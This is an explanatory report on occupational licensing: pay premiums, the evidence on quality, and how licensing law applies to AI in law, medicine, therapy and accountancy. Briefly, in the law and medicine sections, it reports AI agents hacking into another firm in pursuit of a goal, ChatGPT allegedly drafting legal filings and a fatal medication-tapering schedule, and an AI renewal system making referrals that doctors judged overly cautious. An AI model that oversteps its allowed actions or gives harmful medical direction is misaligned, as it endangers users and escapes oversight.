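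Licensed workers earned about 41% more than unlicensed workers before adjusting for differences in their characteristics, and about 8% more afterwards. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects those differences, chiefly in education. The adjusted premium rose from about 4% in 1983 to 11% in 1994, then fell to 6% by 2019.

| Group | Premium in the 1980s (approx. %) | Premium in the 2010s (approx. %) |
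|---|---|---|
| All 22 occupations | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with at most a high-school education | 13 | 8 |
| College graduates | 1 | 6 |
| Opticians in states that license them, compared with states that do not | 10 | 17 |

The growth in the premium went to occupations that already paid well. The premium rose by about 12 percentage points over the period in the best-paid medical occupations, such as doctors, dentists and pharmacists. It ended roughly where it began for lawyers and psychologists, the two well-paid occupations outside medicine. Bae and colleagues attribute the medical gains to licensing rules that kept the supply of health care from growing as fast as demand.

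The same pattern widened pay gaps among licensed workers. In 1983 a licensed worker at the 90th percentile of pay earned about three times as much as one at the 10th. By 2019 the ratio was about four and a half. Inequality among all workers also rose, but by less. Inequality within the best-paid group barely changed, perhaps because long and uniform training keeps everyone's pay above a certain level.

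Over the whole period, women in licensed occupations earned about 12% more than comparable women in unlicensed ones, while men earned only about 1% more, so licensing was associated with a smaller pay gap between the sexes. The premium was also higher for Black workers (10%) and Hispanic workers (12%) than for white workers (8%). But between the 1980s and the 2010s the premium rose by more than five percentage points for men and did not rise for women.

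A study of 22 occupations that every state licenses cannot separate the effect of the licence on pay from the effect of the job. Lawyers may earn more than other people with postgraduate degrees because of the bar exam, or because the work is harder or the hours worse. Two-thirds of the licensed workers in the sample are teachers and nurses, whose pay depends heavily on school and hospital budgets. The study can compare licensed and unlicensed states for opticians, because 20 states licensed them throughout the period and 29 did not. Opticians' growing pay premium is the best evidence in the study that the licence itself raises pay more than it used to.

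Studies disagree on whether licensing raises inequality overall. Dodini compared actual earnings for 2014 to 2017 with estimated earnings without licensing, and found the actual distribution more unequal. Chen, Franko and McGrath (2024), whom Bae and colleagues discuss, found the reverse in state data for 2000 to 2016, with pay premiums in low-paid and middle-paid occupations and none in well-paid ones. Makridis and McLaughlin also found the effects on pay and jobs concentrated in low-wage work. These studies mostly look at different licences. Laws that changed recently tend to cover modestly paid jobs, where a licence may raise some workers' pay, while the old licences for medicine affect people near the top of the pay distribution.

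### Whether clients get better service

Clients' willingness to pay is only an indirect measure of quality. It reflects the quality they believe they are getting, and the usual reason for licensing is that clients cannot judge quality themselves. Direct evidence is thinner, as researchers have measured quality in only a few occupations. Miron disputes that licences raise quality, relying on Janna Johnson's 2026 review of research on American licensing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. But a lack of evidence that licences raise quality is weaker than evidence that they have no benefit.

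The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists earlier studies by occupation. Licensing improved results for midwives' patients and reduced complaints from estate agents' clients. It made no difference for accountants or for teachers in New York, and an early study of dentists gave mixed results. The Institute opposes licensing, which makes the favourable results on its list more credible, though its choice of what counts as a study of quality may still bias the total.

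Teachers are a useful case because pupils take standard tests. Test scores miss much of what teachers do, but they measure what certification is meant to secure more directly than most data on other professions. State certification is normally a licence to teach in public schools, but New York City was short of teachers around 2000 and hired many who were uncertified or had qualified by a short alternative route. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger followed the city's teachers and pupils for six years and found, in a 2008 paper, that certification made at most a small difference to pupils' test scores. Teachers with the same certification status differed widely and persistently in their effect on scores, and a teacher's results in the first two years predicted later results better than certification did.

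In a 2024 article, Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson studied a large online platform where customers choose among plumbers, electricians and other home-repair tradespeople. The platform showed that a tradesperson had a licence only after checking the document, so the researchers could compare how the same person fared before and after the licence was shown. Customers took little notice of it and cared about reviews and prices. Where state rules were stricter, fewer tradespeople competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again.

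Customers can rate punctuality and tidiness but not the wiring behind a wall, so the ratings cannot rule out a gain in safety. The result is harder to reconcile with Kleiner and Soltas's estimate that clients are willing to pay considerably more for licensed work because they value it. If customers ignore licences displayed on a website, either they will pay more because they notice better work in other ways, or the estimate is too high. The estimate ranges from 3% to 13% for each year of required training, depending on the method.

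The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives, whom states and cities began to license at different times between 1900 and 1940. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees compared deaths in childbirth before and after licensing and found that it reduced them by roughly 7%. Childbirth was then dangerous, many midwives had no formal training, and mothers could hardly judge their skill in advance. In theory, a minimum standard should work in these conditions. The result is a poor guide to whether adding another year of study to an already long course would save lives.

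### Doctors and lawyers

The evidence is weakest for the professions where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine and law, because every state requires a licence and there are no unlicensed states for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas say that their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers. Among occupations that only some states license, they found that clients valued the licence more in those that more states licensed. Extrapolating to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that licensing raises willingness to pay by about 50%, enough to make it a net gain. Extrapolating to occupations that no state licenses, they estimate no increase.

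The direction is plausible, since states tend to license riskier work. The figure of 50% deserves little weight, because it lies beyond the data and individual occupations scatter widely around the line. Another reason to discount it is that the law might require far more training than clients would choose, even where some training is worth having. The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, such as people who catch an infection that a careless doctor missed in a patient. Including this harm would strengthen the case for licences in medicine more than in most fields.

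Many doctors trained in the Soviet Union moved to Israel around 1990, and the health ministry's rules made it easier for some of them to requalify than for others. Adriana Kugler and Robert Sauer (2005) used this difference to estimate what the licence was worth. They found that it raised earnings well beyond what the doctors' skills alone would have brought, which points to a rent. The more able immigrants had better prospects outside medicine and were less likely to spend time requalifying, so the requirement lowered the average quality of those who practised. This finding on quality applies only to people who had already trained as doctors, so it doesn't support letting untrained people treat patients.

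Admissions to American medical schools also suggest that doctors earn rent. If the length and cost of training were the only barriers, people would stop applying once the career no longer made up for them, and schools would not have more applicants than places. Applicants have outnumbered places by more than two to one every year since 2003, according to Conversable Economist. Some applicants would make bad doctors, but it seems unlikely that more than half would. Between 2000 and 2022, the number of doctors per head grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and by 1.5% in the average OECD country.

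A cap on training places can raise pay above the competitive level even in a profession that needs a licence. The training may protect patients while the cap mainly keeps doctors' pay high, and no study separates the two effects. These estimates also don't show whether a licensed person improves work that software has already done, because they all compare people with other people.

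## Whether licences keep AI out of professional work

Licensing keeps software out only through specific legal rules, and most of these apply to whoever supplies a service, not to whoever buys it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug breaks no law, and neither does a lawyer who uses AI to do the work of two assistants. Licensing has kept AI companies from openly selling some services without a professional, most clearly therapy in several American states, but it has done much less to keep AI out of professional work.

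### Four legal devices

A reserved act is one that only licensed people may legally do for others, such as prescribing a drug. A company that lets software do it is in much the same position as an unlicensed person, provided a court accepts that the software has performed the act. Most licensing statutes leave open whether software can do so, because their drafters had only people in mind.

A protected title restricts only what a supplier may claim. A company may sell a chatbot that discusses depression as long as it does not call the chatbot a psychologist, so the rule mainly affects how the chatbot is advertised.

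When work requires a licensed person's signature, anyone, or any machine, can prepare it, but a licensed person must approve it. How much this slows automation depends on how long approval takes. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to handle a prescription renewal, but only two if AI has already gathered the patient's history and drafted a decision. A thousand renewals then take 33 hours of a doctor's time instead of 167, even though a doctor still signs every one.

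Liability and payment rules affect the use of AI through costs. Professionals who make mistakes can face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and sometimes the loss of their licence, so they have reason to use AI mainly where errors do little harm or are easy to catch. If health insurers pay only for a licensed clinician's services, an AI company has to charge patients directly. Liability rules can also favour software if its maker doesn't have to pay damages that a professional would.

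| Device | Company selling an AI service to clients | Professional using AI | Client asking a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved act | Barred, if courts treat the service as the reserved act | Usually allowed | Free to ask |
| Protected title | Allowed under another name | Allowed | Free to ask |
| Required signature | Must find a licensed person to sign | Allowed, after checking | Free to ask, but cannot use the answer where the law demands a signed document |
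| Liability and payment rules | Allowed, at the risk of damages or no insurance payment | Allowed, but answers for errors | Free to ask, but may bear the cost of a mistake |

### Law

Illinois bars unlicensed people from practising law under the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, and bars companies from providing legal services to customers under the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit in Chicago that tests how far such laws reach. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer, Nippon Life, in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. Nippon Life alleges that she showed the correspondence to ChatGPT, which agreed that the lawyer had "gaslit" her. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the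 case and then to bring another. By Nippon Life's account, she made more than 60 filings, which included one invented citation.

Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. The complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, alleges that ChatGPT drafted a motion that conflicted with a settlement it had information about. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. OpenAI also argues that software that predicts the next word cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to abet an abuse of the courts. Nippon Life replies that it is suing the company, which trained the system and is responsible for its own product. It has also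 quoted OpenAI's account of how the company's AI agents went to "extreme lengths" to reach a goal when they hacked into another firm.

The case was still pending in October 2026. Kalish thinks that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law, so the court has to decide whether the same is true of software. Nippon Life relied on the Attorney Act, although the 1917 statute is the more obvious fit for a company. A ruling for OpenAI could therefore leave the ban on corporate legal services untested.

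Illinois's Attorney Act fits the public-protection account better, while its 1917 ban on corporate practice is easier to explain as a restriction on rivals. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that the Attorney Act protected clients from unskilled pretenders. Other states trusted clients to choose for themselves. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. By the time Illinois banned corporate practice, companies had begun to compete with lawyers for transactional and clerical work. Nippon Life's complaint fits neither account well, because the insurer is Dela Torre's opponent and wants compensation for the trouble her filings caused, whereas a licensing law should have protected Dela Torre herself if ChatGPT served her badly.

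*Designed to Cross* argues that the dispute is about product liability. On this view, whether a system gives legal information or practises law depends on what its makers built it to refuse, and OpenAI built no such refusal into ChatGPT. If courts adopted that reasoning, licences would matter less, because a company would be liable for a badly designed product in every state, whether or not anyone held a licence for the work.

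If Nippon Life won, the ruling would restrain OpenAI but not people like Dela Torre, because laws on unauthorised practice exempt people who represent themselves. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Methods for detecting AI text make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain, but mistakes alone would not easily explain a steady rise.

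England and Wales restrict less legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including conducting court cases and appearing in court, but leaves general legal advice open to anybody, so a chatbot can explain a contract to a client without authorisation. A firm that runs court claims for clients does need authorisation, and in May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms, authorised one that works entirely through AI. Garfield.Law helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, with services starting at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025).

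The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* lists the conditions of approval. The software takes a step only when the client has approved it, and it may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Instead of banning the software, the regulator made named solicitors answerable for everything it produces and required the firm to carry insurance. A solicitor who cost the firm £120 an hour could spend only one minute on a £2 job, which suggests how little human work this arrangement can involve. The regulator asked for closer oversight of claims in the launch phase, so it probably expects the checking to become lighter.

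### Medicine

American law restricts prescribing more tightly than English law restricts legal advice. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that only licensed prescribers may renew a prescription once its refills run out, and that pharmacists generally do not qualify.

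Utah has let AI renew prescriptions since January 2026, in a pilot run by the company Doctronic. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for a company for one to three years. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. A state cannot waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A change in FDA policy could therefore end the pilot without any new law.

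Doctronic's AI system in Utah renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, covering about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or deal in controlled substances. At first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In later phases, Doctronic will check 10% of cases, and then a random sample. Seven months after it started, the pilot was still in the full-review phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

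Doctronic's own doctors judged the software's decisions in the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and one or the other approved 97% of the recommendations. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, doctors did not approve about 22 recommended renewals and considered about 87 referrals overly cautious.

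Most of the disagreements were thus on the side of caution. But the sample was small, the reviewers worked for the company, and the 97% overstates agreement because the second doctor saw only disputed cases, which could only raise the figure. It also measures agreement with doctors rather than patients' health. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has since begun an independent review.

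Switching from full review to sampling affects doctors' workload more than adopting AI does. If a check takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, doctors spend 33 hours checking 1,000 renewals under full review and a little over three hours when they check one in ten. They would still handle the requests that the software refers to them.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, to adjust doses and check for side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The state did not suspend the pilot but formed a joint working group with the board. It has also signed an agreement with another company, Legion Health (Drug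 Topics, 2026).

Fees alone are unlikely to explain the board's objection. Mello points out that doctors who renew prescriptions by email do so as unpaid administrative work. Doctors do charge for the visits that other renewals require, so their financial interest is mixed. Drug Topics quotes a pharmacy objection that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, while a pharmacist can. That is a good argument against unsupervised software, but it also supports letting pharmacists renew prescriptions, which licensing rules now generally prevent.

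Some medical judgements don't need a doctor's signature, even outside a pilot. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that examines photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for signs of retinal disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA regulates such software as a medical device, a legal route that is not available to a chatbot offering legal advice. Doctors still treat the patients the software refers.

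Patients can avoid all these controls by asking a general chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit in California by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT made the kind of treatment change that Doctronic's contract with Utah forbids, and no such contract covers ChatGPT.

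### Therapy

Lawmakers have restricted AI most in mental health care. In August 2025 Illinois passed an act that bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients in any form, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved, according to the wording reproduced in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025). They may use it for administrative work and, within limits, for supplementary support (DLA Piper, 2025). Violations can be fined up to $10,000 each (Quartz, 2026).

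Nevada's law, signed two months earlier, forbids AI providers to offer systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The test depends on the service, not on who or what performs it, so the law settles in advance the question that Nippon Life has put to the court in Chicago. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five more laws.

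| State | Takes effect | Main rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Signed June 2025 | No AI systems that provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, with limits on their own use of AI |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | No independent delivery of mental health services by AI |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | No AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional |
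| Maine | 29 July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, with limits on therapists' own use of AI |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, with limits on their own use of AI |

Tennessee's law protects only a professional title, as does a similar law Idaho passed in 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, noted in January that Pennsylvania and Florida were also considering bills. The Pennsylvania bill closely resembles the Illinois act and would also require a client's consent before a professional used AI for supplementary support.

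The bans leave large gaps by design. Illinois exempts peer support, pastoral counselling and apps sold purely as self-help, so a company can keep much the same software on the market if it drops the word "therapy" and any features a regulator might treat as therapy. The ban also doesn't stop people from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, as Popular Science noted in *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, and the shortage of therapists that leads many of them to do so remains. The limits on professionals are more likely to work, because the state can inspect their records and take away their licences. Illinois lawyers can use AI to draft twice as many contracts, but therapists there cannot see twice as many clients by letting AI hold routine sessions.

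### Accountancy

In accountancy, the act reserved for licence holders is small compared with the work around it. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) and their firms may issue audit reports in American states, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets only firms registered with a federal oversight board audit listed companies. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires an individual, the senior statutory auditor, to sign an audit firm's report in their own name. A report by AI alone would satisfy none of these laws. But the laws do not reserve the checking behind the report. Junior staff who have not yet qualified have always done much of it under supervision, and software can do it under supervision too.

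Suppose an audit takes 100 hours of a partner's time and 1,500 hours of checking by juniors, about a year's work for one person. If AI does half the checking, a firm with ten such audits a year needs five juniors instead of ten, but it needs the partner as much as before. The signature rule protects the partner's job but not the juniors' jobs, because a partner may sign an audit that software checked. Licensing rules may even harm people who hope to qualify, because American states require CPA candidates to work under supervision for a year or more, and fewer junior jobs would mean fewer places to do that. Law firms can also employ fewer juniors, since a lawyer may sign a contract that software drafted.

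Most American states let anyone prepare tax returns for pay, though Oregon and a few others license preparers. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, tried to make paid preparers pass a competence exam, but in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given the agency that power. Paid preparers must register for an identification number, which they can get without a test of skill. By law, only lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents (whom the IRS licenses) have full rights to represent clients before the IRS.

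Software spread early in tax preparation, an unlicensed field, which is why the Susskinds used the online version as an example. The lack of a licence requirement only partly explains this early spread. Tax returns also follow written rules that ordinary programs could apply long before AI, and people who use the software sign their own returns and answer for the errors, so its makers never needed a licensed person to take responsibility.

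### What AI start-ups and users actually target

If licences kept AI out, companies should build fewer products for licensed work than for similar unlicensed work. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026, PNAS Nexus) provides the nearest evidence, an index of what start-ups sell. It covers AI start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in young companies. A language model compared each start-up's product description with the official short description of each occupation and decided whether the two matched. An occupation's score is its number of matches, scaled from 0 to 1. European start-ups gave similar results.

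General office clerks score highest on the start-up index, and data scientists and market research analysts are also near the top. Judges and paediatric surgeons score low. On an older index, which rates how far AI could perform the abilities an occupation uses, lawyers and database administrators are almost equally exposed, since both reason from rules and put information in order. On the start-up index, however, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. High-school teachers and marriage counsellors, who need a licence in most American states, also have high potential for AI use but attract little interest from start-ups.

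These results are consistent with licences deterring investors, but Fenoaltea and colleagues do not test for that and offer a different explanation. They think that start-ups avoid work in which errors have serious consequences or people object on ethical grounds to a machine deciding. Among the occupations with the highest potential exposure, critical thinking is also crucial in about 65% of those that start-ups mostly ignore, compared with 25% of those that they target most. States tend to license risky and complex work, so licences usually coincide with high risk and skill, and the index cannot separate their effects.

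The index is also a poor guide to how much lawyers use AI. It counts start-ups whose product matches the core of an occupation, which for lawyers is advising and representing clients, so it may miss a research tool that a law firm buys for its staff. Fenoaltea and colleagues do not present it as a measure of current adoption or a forecast. They expect occupations with high potential and low interest from start-ups to use AI mostly for supporting tasks, and signature rules would produce the same pattern.

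Records of AI use also make it hard to isolate the effect of licences. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures the adoption of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, from set-up files published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Oral surgeons, prosthodontists and podiatrists score low, while management analysts and natural sciences managers score high, although an influential forecast from before the current wave of AI put all of them at low risk of automation. Of these occupations, only the low scorers need licences, but they also do manual work on patients. Tapers and tyre builders, who do manual work without that kind of licence, score low too. People who publish files on GitHub are also more likely to write software than to treat patients.

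*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2024, by the pay of the related occupations and the preparation they require. Preparation is a poor proxy for licensing, because a management consultant may study for as long as a dentist but doesn't need a licence to practise. Sorting the same conversations by the share of each occupation's workers who hold a licence would be simple, and would at least show whether Claude is used less in licensed desk jobs than in other desk jobs.

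Some indices assume that liability limits automation. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models score 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. The formula caps the automation score at 0.3 for any activity that carries a severe risk of litigation, and sets it to 0 for any that could injure or kill somebody. Data scientists score about 0.70, while hands-on trades and high-stakes care come out as resistant. The study did not measure whether the risk of a lawsuit stops anyone from using AI, and a different cap would give lawyers and doctors a different score.

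In the study, 31 experts from the technology industry, law, management and related fields rated 100 of the activities for risk. Where the models disagreed with one another, the experts in law and management rated the risk about 0.35 points higher than the models did on a five-point scale. People who would have to answer for an error may therefore hold back from using AI even where it performs well. That would also slow its use in unlicensed firms, which can be sued too.

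### The comparison that would settle it

No published study appears to compare AI's effect on employment in licensed and unlicensed jobs. The nearest research concerns recessions and industrial robots. Blair and Chung (2024) found in *Licensure as a Credential* that unemployment rose about 27% less among licensed workers than among similar unlicensed ones in the recessions of 2008 and 2020. That protection may not extend to AI, because a recession lowers demand for work, while AI offers another way of doing it. A study that the R Street Institute cites concerns industrial robots and workers' chances of moving up the income ladder, but not whether licences keep machines out.

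The design that economists already use for licences could be turned on AI. It would start with desk jobs that only some states license, such as paid tax preparers, court reporters and dietitians, and follow their employment in payroll records from several years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. States that license an occupation may differ in other ways, so the study would also need an occupation that AI hardly affects and that only some states license, such as electricians. With invented figures for the change in employment since 2022, the calculation would look like this:

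| | States that license the occupation | States that do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | −5% | −12% | 7 points |
| Electricians | +5% | +4% | 1 point |

The licence would then have saved about 6 points of employment among tax preparers, after subtracting the 1 point by which licensing states did better anyway.

Employment data alone would not show how a licence had protected jobs. Licensed preparers might keep their jobs because clients could not turn to AI, or because the preparers used AI themselves and cut their fees. A study would need prices and records of AI use to tell these apart. It would also need workers' ages. If a licence protects only the person who signs, employment of experienced workers should fall less in licensing states than elsewhere, while employment of beginners should fall just as fast.

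The new therapy laws took effect at different dates, so researchers could also compare therapists' employment, waiting times and chatbot use on either side of a state line, before and after a ban. A company might withdraw its product everywhere to avoid complying with several state laws, which would hide the effect of any one of them. Most of the bans are also too recent for employment figures to show much.

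Neither design would work for doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses both. Comparisons between countries might help. For example, researchers could compare the market for simple legal advice in England, where anyone may sell it, with the market in Illinois, where a court has yet to decide whether a chatbot may give it.

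## What happened when protected occupations met new competitors

Until researchers make these comparisons, the closest evidence comes from occupations that met cheaper competitors before AI could do professional work. Taxi drivers and doctors had legal protection, but the law did not fully keep out their rivals. Most tax preparers had no licence to protect them. Drivers of horse-drawn wagons had none either, but their reaction to the coming of motor trucks may help predict how people will react to AI in the professions.

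### Taxis and ride-hailing

Many large American cities protected taxi drivers by requiring a licence and capping the number of taxis. New York capped them with tradable permits known as medallions, which owners could use themselves or lease to other drivers. Experienced drivers also had the advantage of knowing the streets, until navigation apps gave the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. Uber, which started in San Francisco in 2010, matched passengers with people driving their own cars, which the caps did not cover. The number of self-employed people in the taxi and limousine industry rose from about 176,000 in 2010 to 480,000 in 2015.

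In *Drivers of Disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2017) made an early estimate of Uber's effect on taxi drivers, using a large household survey to compare the 50 biggest metropolitan areas before and after Uber arrived in each. Hourly earnings fell by up to 10% among drivers employed by a firm and rose by up to 10% among the self-employed. Total taxi work did not fall, and self-employed drivers' hours grew by almost half, although the estimate for hours is imprecise. The published version (2018) puts incumbent drivers' relative loss of earnings at about 10%.

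The survey could not follow the same drivers over time, so it is weak evidence about incumbents. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) point out that the figures for the self-employed mix existing taxi drivers with new Uber drivers. The figures for employees leave out most incumbents, since the industry had about 42,000 employed and 163,000 self-employed drivers in 2010. Abraham and colleagues instead used tax records to follow self-employed people who were already driving in both 2009 and 2010. The table gives their estimates of Uber's effect four years after it arrived. Low earners made less than $12,000 from driving in 2010 and were about half of the group.

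| | Cities with no cap on taxis | Capped cities except New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners: rise in the yearly chance of leaving the industry | 6.6 points | about 4.4 points | about 1.3 points |
| Low earners who stayed: change in annual earnings | about −$600 | about zero | small rise |
| High earners who stayed: change in annual earnings | about −$1,200 | about −$400 | small rise |

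High-earning taxi drivers were no more likely to leave after Uber arrived. In cities without a cap, those who stayed lost almost 7% of what they had earned in 2010. They may have lost more per hour, because drivers' expense claims suggest incumbents drove about 80 more miles a week. Few of the drivers who left found other work, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, though some may have retired. The records stop in 2016, and the number of self-employed drivers roughly doubled again by 2019, so later losses may have been larger.

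Taxi drivers lost least in the cities with caps, even though taxis had been scarcest there and Uber had the most to offer. One possible reason is that scarcity had left many passengers unserved, so Uber could find customers without taking them from taxis. Another is that the cap's benefits went mainly to permit owners. Drivers who lease permits pay more because permits are scarce, so their leases should become cheaper when permits lose value. New York also made Uber drivers take a 24-hour course, pass an exam and a drug test, and register their cars as commercial vehicles. New drivers entered more slowly there than elsewhere, so licensing the new competitors probably helped existing drivers.

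New York's taxi permit owners did far worse. The price of a permit, called a medallion, depends on the income buyers expect from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that leasing out a medallion brings in $50,000 a year after costs and buyers want a 5% return. They will pay $1m for it. If competition cuts the income to $10,000, the price falls to $200,000. Someone who borrowed to buy at $1m has lost $800,000, while the seller keeps the full $1m.

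In an investigation for the New York Times, Rosenthal found that the price of a New York taxi medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1m in 2014, although drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders made risky loans, and some industry leaders deliberately overpaid to push prices up, so Uber cannot be the only cause of the crash that followed. The price fell to about $150,000, according to *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022). Some owners owed as much as $750,000, and their monthly payments averaged $2,200, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission. Even after the city had begun to subsidise debt relief, lenders foreclosed on 253 medallions in three months, THE CITY reported.

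This happened without New York abolishing its cap, because the cap did not cover rides booked through an app. Law students, like medallion buyers, borrow to buy entry to a restricted market, and they bear the loss if a substitute appears that the restriction does not cover. Unlike a medallion, a law degree cannot be resold or repossessed, but it may help its owner in another job.

### Doctors and nurse practitioners

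American doctors have kept most of their barriers to entry. Places in traditional medical schools have grown more slowly than the population since 1980. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) describes further limits after medical school. New doctors must train in a hospital residency, and a hospital that wants to add residents in a specialty needs permission from a committee made up mainly of doctors. Since 1998 the federal government has capped the number of residents it subsidises at most hospitals.

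Some of these limits came from a bad forecast. In 1981 a federal committee predicted that the country would have 145,000 too many doctors by 2000. Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates from traditional schools hardly grew until the mid-2000s. In 2005 the committee's successor predicted a shortage of 85,000 by 2020. A profession that cut training places now because it expected AI to do the work could make the same mistake, and reversing the cut would take most of a decade.

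Patients found alternatives to doctors in nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can do much of a family doctor's work. Since 1984, 27 states have allowed nurse practitioners to diagnose, treat and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Employment in such occupations has grown almost three times as fast as employment of doctors. Nurse anaesthetists mostly treated low-risk patients in 2005, but by 2021 that was no longer true.

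Gottlieb and Nicholson explain the change partly by Stigler's theory. Before 1980 patients paid doctors high prices but had no organisation to oppose them. Now the three largest private insurers cover 122 million people and negotiate fees on their behalf, and states spend more on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, than on anything except schools. Insurers and states both have reason to want cheaper providers. In 2024 nurse practitioners earned $129,000 on average, less than half as much as primary care doctors, and nurse anaesthetists earned $232,000, compared with $523,000 for anaesthesiologists. Lawyers and accountants also have large companies as clients, with similar bargaining power, but people who need a will have no insurer to lobby for lower prices.

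Primary care doctors, whose work nurse practitioners can most easily do, seem to have little rent left. After allowing for hours and years of training, they earn slightly less over a career than lawyers, while other doctors earn much more. But lawyers are also licensed, so their pay may include some rent too, and the comparison may understate how much primary care doctors have left. Competition may also not be the cause of primary care doctors' lower pay, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets fees that favour specialists, and that alone could hold down pay in primary care.

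Specialists kept their advantage. Orthopaedic surgeons averaged $680,000 in 2024, and a surgeon can earn more when a physician assistant takes over the low-fee appointments. Doctors as a whole did not become poorer either. Many earned four to six times as much as a typical registered nurse in 1980, and eight to ten times as much by 2024. As the population aged, demand grew quickly enough to provide work for both doctors and their substitutes.

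Gottlieb and Nicholson estimate how easily nurse practitioners and doctors can replace each other by comparing places that are more and less attractive to doctors. Areas with more graduates, which attract doctors, have fewer nurse practitioners per doctor and pay them more relative to doctors. These differences imply an elasticity of substitution of about 2, so if nurse practitioners became 10% cheaper relative to doctors, employers would use about 20% more of them per doctor. The estimate is too high if graduates are more likely than other people to prefer seeing a doctor.

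*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) used changes in state law to test the effects of restricting nurse practitioners. It found that where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours, while doctors earned more and worked longer. Tighter rules also raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3% to 16%, so patients as well as nurses bore the cost of the restriction. Infant mortality and malpractice insurance premiums were no lower in the stricter states, although these are crude measures of the quality of a check-up.

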